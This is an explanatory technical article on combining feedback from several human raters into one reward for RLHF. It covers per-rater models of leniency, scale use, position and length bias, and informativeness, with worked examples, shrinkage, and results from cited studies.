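# Combining Feedback from Several Human Raters into One Reward: Modelling Each Rater's Bias and Informativeness

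## What is lost when every rater is treated alike?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it for goals that people can recognise but nobody can write as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a backflip by a simulated robot. The people who judge the outputs are called raters, annotators, labelers, teachers or experts. Developers use their judgments to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well.

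A large project needs more judgments than one person can give, so developers hire a team of raters. They usually pool the labels, fitting a single reward to all of them as if they came from one rater. The alternative is to estimate a few parameters for each rater from that rater's answers, then use them to correct for the rater's biases and give more weight to more informative answers. How much this can help depends on what pooling loses, which depends on how the raters differ.

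### From judgments to a reward

Two common forms of feedback are ratings, which place one output on a scale, say from 0 to 100, and pairwise comparisons, which name the better of two outputs. Ratings also show how much better one output is than another, but people find them harder to give. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes numerical scores as often poorly calibrated and more open to inconsistency between raters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and found consistent comparisons much easier to obtain than consistent scores.

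Comparisons have become the standard form of feedback, but they omit the strength of a preference. Casper and colleagues give an example in which a rater always values outputs of type A at 1. The rater values outputs of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their merit in the other 60% and values them at 0. The rater will choose A in 60% of comparisons, although B's average value is 4.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Almost all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r is the reward and Δr is the reward gap between two answers to the same prompt, the better-scored answer wins with probability σ(Δr), where σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)). A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Chess ratings similarly predict who wins from the difference between two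 players' points. Only gaps matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing.

Fitting the reward then means choosing the scores under which the observed choices are most probable. In practice a computer minimises the pooled loss:

L(r) = − Σᵢ log σ(Δrᵢ)

The index i runs over the comparisons, and Δrᵢ is the score of the answer the rater chose minus the score of the one they rejected. No term depends on who made the comparison. Each label's effect on the reward is weighted by 1 − σ(Δrᵢ), so labels that contradict the current reward have the most effect. If the current gap between the two scores is 2, a label that agrees with it has weight 0.12 and a label that contradicts it has weight 0.88. One careless label on an easy pair can therefore offset about seven careful ones.

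OpenAI treated every rater alike when it trained InstructGPT, a language model meant to follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. OpenAI fitted one reward model to all the pairs, using the pooled loss with no term for the contractor. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

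When several raters judge the same item, developers often keep only the majority label. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that reward models are currently trained to predict this label, and that the final score no longer shows whether the raters were divided.

### From the reward to a trained system

The AI system in training is a policy, written π: for each prompt x it assigns a probability to every possible answer y. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward of the answers while a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, π_ref. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

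π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(Δr/λ), so the size of the reward gap Δr matters as well as its sign.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that this equation also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads r(x,y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x). In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt the Z term cancels, which leaves a reward gap made only of the policy's own probabilities. Inserting that gap into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), where y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one:

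L(π) = − Σᵢ log σ( λ log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − λ log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

DPO is much simpler to run because it needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. But it makes the same statistical assumption as methods that train an explicit reward model, since its loss still sums over labels without regard to who gave them. The reward is implicit in the policy, so pooling the labels affects the policy in the same way it would affect an explicit reward.

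### Four ways in which raters differ

One way raters differ is in their personal scales and habits. A strict rater's 50 may mean the same as a generous rater's 70. In comparisons, a rater may favour the longer or more confident answer whatever its content, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both tendencies among the common sources of error in preference data. Such tendencies are rater bias, meaning that they are systematic and do not come from the quality the developers want to measure. A whole team can share the same bias. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports figures from an early language-model project in which raters chose among four outputs. The project's researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their paid raters only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Carelessness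 may explain some of that gap, and the rest would be a shared tendency that comparing raters with each other cannot expose.

Ratings also contain random noise. A tired or indifferent rater gives answers that carry little or no information, and so does a careful rater who has no opinion on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They also compared the scores that the same person gave to pairs of similar prompts on a 100-point scale. The median rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, and on about a third in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Some of these differences may be justified, since most of the paired prompts were not identical. Still, the figures suggest that noise doesn't come only from a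 few bad workers whom a screening test could remove.

A rater who has misread the instructions, or who wants to sabotage the system, may consistently pick the worse answer. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, argue that a single notion of label noise cannot cover this case. Developers should give an uninformative rater less weight, but they can reverse the answers of a consistently wrong rater and use them. Filtering that rater out discards useful information.

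Finally, raters may want different things. A detailed answer pleases one user and is too wordy for another, and neither is mistaken. Methods that model individual raters usually treat scale, noise and reversal as error around a shared right answer. When raters differ in values, there is no shared right answer, and "correcting" the difference means overruling somebody. Casper and colleagues object to pooling because current techniques model differences between raters as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail and under-represented groups may be disadvantaged.

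It is impossible to tell from a single label which of these causes produced it. The causes are also hard to separate in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each rater will repeat their own answers on a retest, and it is debatable whether the two differ in values or in how they read the question.

### A worked example

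Suppose two raters judge pairs of answers whose true reward gap is 2. One is careful and follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, choosing the better answer 88% of the time. The other guesses, and so chooses it 50% of the time. If each supplies half the labels, the better answer wins 69% of the comparisons. Minimising the pooled loss gives σ(Δr) = 0.69, so the fitted gap is about 0.80 instead of 2. The same arithmetic for other gaps gives the following.

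| True gap Δr | Careful rater picks the better answer | Random rater | Pooled | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |

Pooling preserves the order of the answers, provided that both raters cover all items alike, but it distorts the spacing between them. Because half the labels are coin tosses, the pooled share can't exceed 75% and the fitted gap can't exceed 1.10, however bad the worse answer is. This weakens the training of the policy. With λ = 1, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 7.4, while the pooled gap of 0.80 multiplies them by only 2.2. Lowering λ would strengthen the training again, but it wouldn't restore the spacing, because it scales all gaps by the same factor and pooling shrinks large gaps more than small ones.

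The damage is worse when raters cover different topics. If the random rater alone judges the medical questions, the expected share there is 50%, the fitted gap is 0, and the policy learns nothing about medicine from human feedback except chance patterns in a finite set of random labels. A per-rater model could at most show that these labels carry no information, since no statistical method can recover preferences that nobody expressed. Knowing who gave which label helps most when the careful rater has supplied some of the medical labels. If that share were a tenth, pooling would fit a gap of 0.15, although the careful labels alone would give the full gap of 2.

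Uneven coverage of this kind does occur. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, human feedback often did only about as well as artificial, error-free feedback that used 40% fewer labels. They suggest three possible causes: human error, inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same run, and contractors working at uneven rates, which bunched labels in narrow parts of the game. They did not test which was responsible.

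The same arithmetic applies to the other kinds of error. If the random rater is replaced with a reversed one, who picks the better answer 12% of the time, the pooled share is exactly 50% and the fitted gap is zero, even though both raters' choices closely track the reward. If two answers are equal in quality but one is longer, a rater whose liking for length is worth 2 points picks the longer answer 88% of the time, while an unbiased colleague picks it 50% of the time. The pooled reward is then 0.80 points higher for the longer answer because of its length alone.

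A majority vote offers less protection against random raters than it seems to. Three careful raters who vote on a pair with a gap of 2 find the better answer 96% of the time. One careful rater and two random ones find it 69% of the time, which is worse than asking the careful rater alone. The results of real votes can also depend on who takes part. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters had also scored the prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency did not simply cancel out. Some of that difference could come from the scale, since random answers between 0 and 100 average 50, which is too low for prompts that deserve a higher score. The flips show that the choice of raters affects the labels, but the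 paper does not establish whether removing raters improves the resulting reward model.

Developers have long made some allowance for noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which changes the choice probability to 0.9σ(Δr) + 0.05 and reduces the influence of a wrong label on an easy pair. A shared error rate of 50% can even correct the estimate in the table above, because the pooled 69% then implies the true gap of 2. But this correction fails when coverage is uneven, because a shared rate ignores which rater gave each label. On a topic that only the careful rater has judged, the better answer wins 88% of the time. The formula cannot reach that share with a 50% error rate, so the fitted gap grows without limit.

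The usual quality check, the rate at which raters agree, doesn't show whether rater identity matters either. Casper and colleagues cite rates between 63% and 77% from three language-model projects. The InstructGPT contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that all pairs are equally hard and that mistakes are independent, this figure fits a team in which everybody is right 84% of the time, but it fits equally well a team in which two-thirds are always right and one-third guess. The first team has no differences to model. In the second, a third of the labels are worthless, and a per-rater model could be used to identify the raters who gave them.

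### Where per-rater models came from

The idea of estimating raters along with the answers is older than RLHF. It comes from the statistics of crowdsourcing, where researchers buy many cheap labels from online workers of unknown skill. Hosseini and colleagues describe two of the main precursors. GLAD, from 2009, infers the true labels while estimating each worker's expertise, which is positive for reliable workers, zero for uninformative ones and negative for adversarial ones. Crowd-BT, from 2013, extends the Bradley–Terry model with a probability that each worker reports the right winner.

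Both methods work on a fixed set of items, which GLAD labels and Crowd-BT ranks. A reward model must score outputs that no rater has seen, and its errors affect later training, because the policy it shapes produces the next outputs that raters compare. Reward-learning researchers took up the idea from about 2022, at first specifying rater skills in advance and later estimating them from the feedback. The idea has since been applied to language models. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, infers a reliability score for each rater and uses it to set how strongly a label changes the policy. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) still listed modelling separate feedback sources as an opportunity for research, one that might correct individual biases and detect how informative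 each source is.

Kaufmann and colleagues note that learning one model of the group's average preference is more common than learning each rater's preference separately. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that the standard preference model "implicitly assumes homogeneous feedback", meaning that it applies the same probabilities whoever provides the label. They describe a common remedy, a rationality parameter β_k that multiplies the reward gap by a different number for each rater k.

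## How can a rater's personal scale and habits be corrected?

Numerical ratings expose a rater's habits more directly than comparisons do, and two numbers describe the simplest of them. When rater k scores an answer whose shared reward is r, the usual model is

rating = a_k + b_k·r + noise

The offset a_k is the rater's leniency, such as a generous rater's habit of adding a few points to everything. The slope b_k is how much of the scale the rater uses. Someone who rates every answer between 45 and 55 has a slope near zero, while someone who ranges from 10 to 95 has a steep one. To correct a rating, developers compute (rating − a_k)/b_k, which puts all raters on the scale of the shared reward. But nobody knows a_k, b_k or r beforehand, and a rater with a high average may be generous or may have received good answers.

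### Why raters need items in common

Items that both raters have scored help to separate these explanations. Suppose rater A gives answer X a 7 and rater B gives answer Y a 5. X has the higher raw score, but both raters also scored a third answer, Z, which A gave an 8 and B gave a 4. If the two differ only in leniency, A scores 4 points higher than B, so X would get a 3 on B's scale, which is lower than Y's 5.

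One shared item is enough here because the difference in leniency is one unknown and Z supplies one equation. If the slopes may differ too, there are two unknowns. A's scores then convert to B's scale as m + s × (A's score), and Z gives only the equation m + 8s = 4. X converts to 3 on B's scale if s = 1, to 3.5 if s = 0.5, and to 1 if s = 3. Y stays ahead of X in all three cases, because A rates Z above X and B rates Y above Z, but the size of the lead is unknown. The order of other answers is also unknown. For example, if B gave an answer W a 2, X ranks above W when s = 1 and below it when s = 3. A second shared item determines both m and s, provided its quality differs from Z's. If A gives it a 6 and B gives it a 3, two points on A's scale equal one on B's, so s = 0.5 and X converts to 3.5.

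Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021), in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, proved how much raters' items must overlap to recover the items' true qualities when scales are linear and ratings contain no noise. Each rater starts as a group of one, and two groups merge whenever they have scored at least two of the same items. Recovery is possible if and only if one group ends up covering every item. Two raters therefore need not have any items in common, as long as other raters link them. If the merging stops early, a rater from one group can score two items from another so that the groups can merge.

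They then simulated a conference with 1,000 papers and 1,000 reviewers, and tried to pick the best tenth of the papers. With noisy reviewers, averaging raw scores found 39% of the right papers and calibration found 80%. On real homework grades from a university course, treating the teaching assistants' marks as correct, the same method picked the top half with 82.2% precision, compared with 80.9% for plain averages. The simulated reviewers were designed to have linear scales, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

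Even perfect linking recovers the qualities only up to a common shift and stretch. Metz and colleagues describe a tendency to give more positive than negative ratings. If the whole team shares a habit like this, detecting it requires outside information, such as a reference set of answers with known scores.

A straight line also fits badly when the scale has only a few steps. Psychologists and education researchers use the many-facet Rasch model for such ratings. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to scores for text summaries from both people and language models. Leaving out a term for the quality being rated, the model is

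log [P(rating = c+1) / P(rating = c)] = r − severity_k − step_c

Severity is leniency with the sign reversed, and step_c is how hard it is to get from category c to the next. If one rater is stricter than another by 1, their odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring categories are lower by a factor of 2.7. Raters can also be machines. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted Rasch models to hate-speech ratings from nine language models and found that the language models differed systematically from human raters in severity and in how they used the scale.

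### When a rater has given few ratings

The quickest correction subtracts each rater's average from their ratings and divides by their standard deviation, so raters don't need to have rated the same items. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) includes this method in its simulations. It works if all raters have received answers of similar quality. If a rater happens to receive three excellent answers, the correction removes credit those answers deserve, and an average of three ratings is a poor measure of a rater's leniency. John Langford, who chaired the programme of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

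Shrinkage reduces the harm from small samples by pulling each rater's estimate towards the group average. Suppose true leniencies vary between raters with standard deviation τ, and a rater's individual ratings scatter around their own line with standard deviation σ. If the rewards are known, the raw estimate of a_k is the average amount by which the rater's n_k ratings exceed what the rewards predict. Its error variance is σ²/n_k. The best compromise between that estimate and the group average gives the raw estimate the weight

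τ² / (τ² + σ²/n_k)

and gives the group average the rest. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. It is Bayesian because the spread of the group serves as a prior belief about each member, and empirical because τ comes from the same data: it is what remains of the variation between raters' raw estimates after subtracting the variation that noise alone would produce.

With τ = 1 and σ = 1.5, the weight is 0.69 for a rater with 5 ratings and 0.96 for one with 50. If each appears to be 2 points more generous than average, the method estimates leniency of 1.4 points for the first and 1.9 for the second. This adjustment reduces the expected squared error.

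| Ratings given | Weight | Error if everyone gets the group average | Error of the raw estimate | Error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.045 | 0.043 |

With a single rating, the raw correction is worse than no correction. Shrinkage is better than both in every row, but only if τ is estimated well.

Slopes can be shrunk in the same way, but their error variance is σ²/(n_k·V), where V is the variance of the reward among the answers the rater saw. A rater who has judged only mediocre answers therefore provides very little evidence about their slope, even after many ratings.

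### A test on chatbot ratings

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this method to reward models. Raj first trained a reward model on pooled comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, and used its scores in place of r. Raters needed no items in common because the model had scored every answer that any of them had rated. Without changing the reward model, Raj then fitted a line from its scores to the rater's own for each of 1,394 raters with at least six ratings, and shrank the offset and the slope separately towards the group's.

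Raj tested this with five-fold cross-validation within raters, fitting the line on four-fifths of each rater's ratings and predicting the remaining fifth, in rotation. The pooled baseline, which used one offset and one slope for everybody, had a root-mean-square error of 25.52 points on the 100-point scale. Fitting a separate line for each rater reduced the error to 23.73, and adding shrinkage reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% below the baseline. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, the reduction was 9.66%.

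Most of the gain on PRISM came from correcting for leniency. Shrunken offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and shrunken slopes alone by 0.74%. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores at random, because knowing that somebody usually gives high ratings helps predict their next rating, whatever answer they are rating. On PluriHarms, either correction alone made predictions worse, and only the two together improved them.

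Harder tests reduced the gain on PRISM to 7.55% when Raj predicted each rater's later ratings from their earlier ones, and to 5.88% when he held out whole conversations. Shrinkage did better than the baseline from five ratings per rater, whereas lines fitted without shrinkage needed about twenty to match it. At around three ratings, even shrinkage did worse than the baseline. Shrinkage also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raj recommends an audit where unusual raters matter, because shrinkage pulls people with few ratings hardest towards everyone else's habits.

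These results show that the correction predicts each rater's own ratings better, but not that it improves the shared reward. A line with a positive slope never changes which of two answers scores higher, so the share of comparisons predicted correctly was 68.34% both before and after the correction. Averaging the raters' lines does not help either, since the average of a_k + b_k·r over a fixed group is the same reward with a different zero and unit. When a policy is trained on this reward, the new zero is absorbed into the constant Z(x), and the new unit has the same effect as a change in λ.

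Raj does report two gains in training. In one experiment, reinforcement learning on the uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy moved far enough from its starting point, while training on the corrected reward did not. A change in the reward's unit might explain the difference. In the other, he relabelled comparisons with the corrected reward and trained new policies on them by DPO, which raised accuracy on the comparisons of unseen users by 12.9 percentage points for one language model and 8.8 for another. But if the same rater's line applies to both answers in a pair, the uncorrected reward would have produced the same labels, so the improvement may come from replacing noisy human labels with a model's more consistent ones.

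To improve the shared reward, developers would have to use the rater parameters while fitting it, so that a strict rater's 50 and a generous rater's 70 count as the same evidence.

### The case for using only rankings

All of this assumes that raters' scales are roughly linear, and they may not be. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine a moderate reviewer whose 0.2 means the same as an extreme reviewer's 0.1, but whose 0.3 means the same as the extreme reviewer's 0.9. No single offset and slope fits both facts well across the whole scale. If we know only that each rater gives better answers higher scores, the only usable information seems to be the order in which each rater puts their own items. Many researchers have concluded this and advise discarding the numbers or asking for rankings in the first place. In the example of A and B, the rankings were enough to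 put Y above X.

Wang and Shah disprove what they call a widespread belief, that only rankings are useful when raters' scales are arbitrary. Suppose two raters each score one of two answers, assigned at random. Neither rater ranks the two answers, so a method that uses only rankings must guess. Always choosing the answer with the higher score is no safer, because if one rater's scores are always higher than the other's, this method is right exactly half the time. Wang and Shah's rule chooses the higher-scored answer with probability (1 + w)/2, where w grows with the gap between the scores, for example w = gap/(1 + gap). They prove that this rule is right more than half the time for any pair of scales, as long as each rater gives better answers higher scores.

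Suppose, for example, that the generous rater would give the better answer 9 and the worse one 8, while the strict rater would give them 4 and 2. If the generous rater gets the better answer, the scores are 9 and 2, and the rule correctly picks the higher score 94% of the time. If the generous rater gets the worse answer, the scores are 8 and 4. The rule then picks the higher score 90% of the time, because the gap is smaller, and is right only in the other 10%. If both assignments are equally likely, the rule is right 52% of the time. It does better than chance because the gap is always larger when the better answer has the higher score.

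An advantage of two percentage points does not make the method practical, and the rule can do worse than choosing the higher score when raters are well calibrated. In Wang and Shah's simulation with one biased rater, a rule of this kind made about 9% fewer errors than guessing. With two perfectly calibrated raters it made about 25% fewer, but choosing the higher score would have made none. The theorem shows that scores contain information beyond their order, but it doesn't show that collecting ratings is better than collecting rankings. Wang and Shah also limit their argument to careful work such as peer review. They note that in quick crowdsourced tasks, rankings are often easier to give and scores may contradict them.

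Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Benefits of Diversity* for collecting both ratings and comparisons. They treat a rating as a comparison between the rated item and an imaginary one whose quality the model also learns. In simulations with a fixed budget, a mix of ratings and comparisons did better than either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the algorithm directed comparisons towards those items. Ratings efficiently identify the good items, and comparisons separate items that would all receive top marks. The imaginary item is the same for all raters, and giving each rater a separate one would be a natural way to model differences in leniency.

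### What comparisons remove and what they leave

Comparisons get rid of leniency without any estimation. Suppose a rater judges two answers by an inner score of the form a_k + b_k·r and chooses the higher. The difference between the scores is

(a_k + b_k·r₁) − (a_k + b_k·r₂) = b_k·Δr

The offset cancels when a rater compares two answers. If the noise in the inner scores gives the Bradley–Terry curve with its usual spread, the rater chooses the first answer with probability σ(b_k·Δr), so the slope b_k is the rationality parameter β_k. If the amount of noise differs between raters, β_k is the slope divided by the size of that rater's noise. A rater who uses the whole scale but has proportionally more noise therefore chooses no more reliably than one who uses a narrower range with less noise.

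Other habits survive because they affect the two answers differently. Some raters favour whichever answer appears first, and some favour the longer one. The simplest remedy is to add terms for these habits inside σ. With Δr now the reward of the first-shown answer minus that of the second, and ΔL the difference in length,

P(rater k picks the first answer) = σ(β_k·Δr + c_k + d_k·ΔL)

Here c_k is the rater's pull towards the first position and d_k the pull towards length. For example, a rater with β_k = 1, c_k = 1 and d_k = 0 compares two answers with a true reward gap of 2. The rater picks the better answer σ(2 + 1) ≈ 95% of the time when it comes first and σ(2 − 1) ≈ 73% of the time when it comes second. Half the sum of 3 and 1 gives the reward gap, 2, and half their difference gives the bias, 1. If the order were random and the bias were not modelled, the better answer would still score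 higher, but its pooled share of 84% would shrink the fitted gap to 1.67.

Several recent systems for ranking language models contain terms of this kind. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI data analysts from users' votes, adjusts for position and estimates how each report's features relate to users' preferences. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds terms for each judge's position bias, for length, and for a judge's affinity to particular models, such as a model's preference for its own answers. The same approach can represent an evaluator who favours a group of items. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of a gender bias that affects hiring comparisons between a man and a woman.

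Separate bias terms don't always change the result much. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) let a judge's position bias vary with the feature under comparison. The biases differed significantly, but allowing for this changed the fitted scores by a median of only 1% of their spread, which the paper attributes to the design of its model. The biases varied by feature, not by rater, so this is only indirect evidence about people.

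A bias toward longer answers is harder to correct than a bias toward an answer's position. Developers can swap the order of two answers without changing their quality, but a longer answer may be better because it contains more. If every rater favors length equally, the data fit equally well whether that preference is assigned to d_k or to the reward. Without outside information, developers can therefore identify only differences between raters as bias. Xing (2026) proves a related limit in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*: comparisons alone generally cannot separate the reward from the rater's attention and default tendencies, and more data of the same kind do not help. Votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, also contained more circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) than chance would produce, and no single reward can represent such preferences.

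### Raters who are only sometimes biased

A term inside σ assumes that quality and habit act together, so a large enough difference in quality always overcomes the habit. Someone who clicks on the left answer without reading behaves differently. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, proposed a mixture for such cases:

P(rater k picks the first answer) = w_k·σ(Δr) + (1 − w_k)·σ(x·v_k)

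With probability w_k, rater k judges quality. Otherwise the rater's choice depends only on irrelevant features x of the task, such as position or background design, and on the rater's sensitivity v_k to each. Easy pairs distinguish this model from one that adds a fixed bias c_k to the difference in quality. Suppose the better answer is ahead by 4 but appears second. A rater with a bias of c_k = 1 towards the first answer still picks the better one 95% of the time, whereas a rater who judges quality 70% of the time and otherwise clicks on the first answer picks it 69% of the time.

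Bugakova and colleagues tested their model on 13,856 judgments by 624 workers about which of two texts was harder to read. They added simulated workers who always chose the first text, up to one for every real worker. Their model was the most accurate even without simulated workers, and its accuracy stayed steady as they were added, while that of the other methods fell. Crowd-BT, one of those other methods, gives a worker who always chooses the first text a correctness probability q_k near 0.5, as if the worker answered at random, and so loses any information in that worker's unbiased answers.

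The results were less clear for search engine comparisons. When the researchers added a mix of workers who favoured the left side and workers who favoured one company's results, both their model and Crowd-BT identified the better system, but Crowd-BT looked more stable. In a separate simulation with about 40 comparisons per worker, the correlation between estimated and true values was 0.92 for item scores but only about 0.5 for workers' sensitivities to each feature, so sensitivity estimates probably need shrinkage as much as leniency estimates do.

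These models need a list of the irrelevant features. Some errors depend on what the answers say. In a famous example from psychology, people read about an outspoken woman called Linda, and most judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to estimate the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a bias like this one. They then give that comparison its own rationality parameter,

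β = σ(steepness × (threshold − D))

and tune the steepness and threshold on held-out data. With a steepness of 10 and a threshold of 0.5, for instance, a choice with D = 0.2 gets β = 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. This β belongs to a comparison and not to a person, so a rater who avoids the trap keeps full weight even on a question that misleads most people.

Horter and colleagues used simulated labels instead of human raters, on about 30,000 test questions covering around 30 cognitive biases. The labels preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on them with any fixed β gave the right answer about 1.7% of the time. With the adjusted β it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. The poor result with a fixed β is expected, because a common multiplier changes the size of the fitted reward but not its direction, and most of the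 labels favoured the biased answer. In the illustration above, three biased labels with β = 0.05 pull on an initially neutral reward with a combined strength of 0.15, while the single correct label pulls with a strength of 0.95.

The judging model supplies the information that reverses the majority. The trained model improved by over 80 percentage points on types of bias that the judging model recognised more than 85% of the time, and hardly at all on those it recognised little better than chance. The method also reduces a suspect label's influence without using the information the label may contain, whereas a position term can recover information from a biased choice. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic to let a language model discount what people explicitly chose. They defend doing so for errors that psychologists have documented over decades, but that defence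 would not cover a preference that the judging model merely flags as unusual.

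## How is a rater's informativeness written into the model?

Even after a model corrects for leniency or a preference for long answers, raters still differ in how closely their choices follow the shared reward. Most researchers describe this difference with one number per rater, which they put in one of two places in the Bradley–Terry formula.

The scaled model puts it inside σ. If Δr is the reward of answer A minus that of answer B, rater k picks A with probability

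σ(β_k·Δr)

The correctness model, which Crowd-BT uses, puts it outside:

q_k·σ(Δr) + (1 − q_k)·σ(−Δr)

The rationality parameter β_k changes how large the reward gap looks to the rater, but the correctness probability q_k does not. In the correctness model, the rater forms a judgment as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, then reports it with probability q_k and reports the opposite otherwise. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe this as a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, one with the reward r and one with −r. Even a rater with q_k = 1 picks the worse answer 12% of the time when the gap is 2. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers by using 0.9σ(Δr) + 0.05, which is the correctness model with q = 0.95 for every rater.

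### Close calls and slips

Because σ(−Δr) equals 1 − σ(Δr), the correctness model can also be written as

½ + (2q_k − 1)·(σ(Δr) − ½)

This form shows that q_k compresses the whole Bradley–Terry curve towards 50%. The rater picks the better answer with a probability below q_k, however obvious that answer is. The scaled model has no such ceiling, so for any rater with a positive β_k, the probability of picking the better answer approaches 100% as the gap grows.

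| Gap Δr | Bradley–Terry | Scaled model, β = 0.5 | Correctness model, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 68% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 80% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 89% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 99% | 90% |

The rater with β = 0.5 makes mistakes when comparing answers of similar quality. This could be somebody who lacks the knowledge to see small differences but recognises a bad answer. The rater with q = 0.9 does better on these comparisons but sometimes makes mistakes even on easy ones, for example by clicking the wrong button.

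β and q are hard to tell apart without easy pairs. A rater who is right 73% of the time at a gap of 2 could have β = 0.5 or q = 0.80. At a gap of 6, the rater would be right 95% of the time if β = 0.5, but 80% of the time if q = 0.80.

β_k is not an accuracy rate, because accuracy also depends on the pairs the rater happens to see. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calculates how the two combine. When β times the standard deviation of the reward gaps is 1, raters label about 67.5% of pairs correctly, and when it is 2, about 78%. Developers could get the second figure by finding raters with twice the β or by showing the same raters answers that differ twice as much. It also means that β_k has a definite value only once something fixes the unit of the reward.

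### Random and reversed raters

Both models can represent a reliable rater (β = 1 or q = 1), a random one (β = 0 or q = ½) and a reversed one (β = −1 or q = 0). The two formulas give identical predictions at these values. They differ in between and above β = 1, where only the scaled model can represent a rater who is more consistent than the Bradley–Terry curve predicts.

At intermediate values of β and q, the models also differ in how much weight they give a surprising label. In the pooled loss, a label that contradicts a current reward gap of 2 pulls on the reward with a weight of 0.88. The weight is 0.37 in the scaled model with β = 0.5, and 0.43 in the correctness model with q = 0.9. If the label contradicts a gap of 6, the weight rises to almost 1 in the pooled loss and 0.48 in the scaled model, but falls to 0.02 in the correctness model, which in effect treats the label as a slip by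 the rater. This protects the reward from careless labels on easy pairs, but if the reward is badly wrong about a pair, it also reduces the weight of labels that could correct the error.

Tests on real raters have not settled which model is better. Shejole and colleagues fitted both to 250,249 judgments of which of two photographed people was older. Their version of the scaled model put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, Crowd-BT 79.17%, and the pooled Bradley–Terry model 79.01%. On 11,763 judgments of which text was harder to read, Crowd-BT scored 70.02%, the scaled model 69.59%, and the pooled model 68.04%. In both cases, having a parameter for each rater made more difference than where it went in the formula. The photograph data may also be a poor test of the correctness model, because the dataset's creators had removed workers who did badly on pairs with a large age gap, where slips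 are easiest to see.

Hosseini and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot on comparisons from five simulated raters, of whom two were reliable, two random and one reversed. The robot reached a score of about 950 with their scaled model, while with the correctness model it levelled off around 850 and later dropped to about 700. Both formulas represent these five raters exactly, so the difference must come from how training went rather than from the formulas. They had added several stabilising steps to the scaled model, and a version without the last of them levelled off at about 550.

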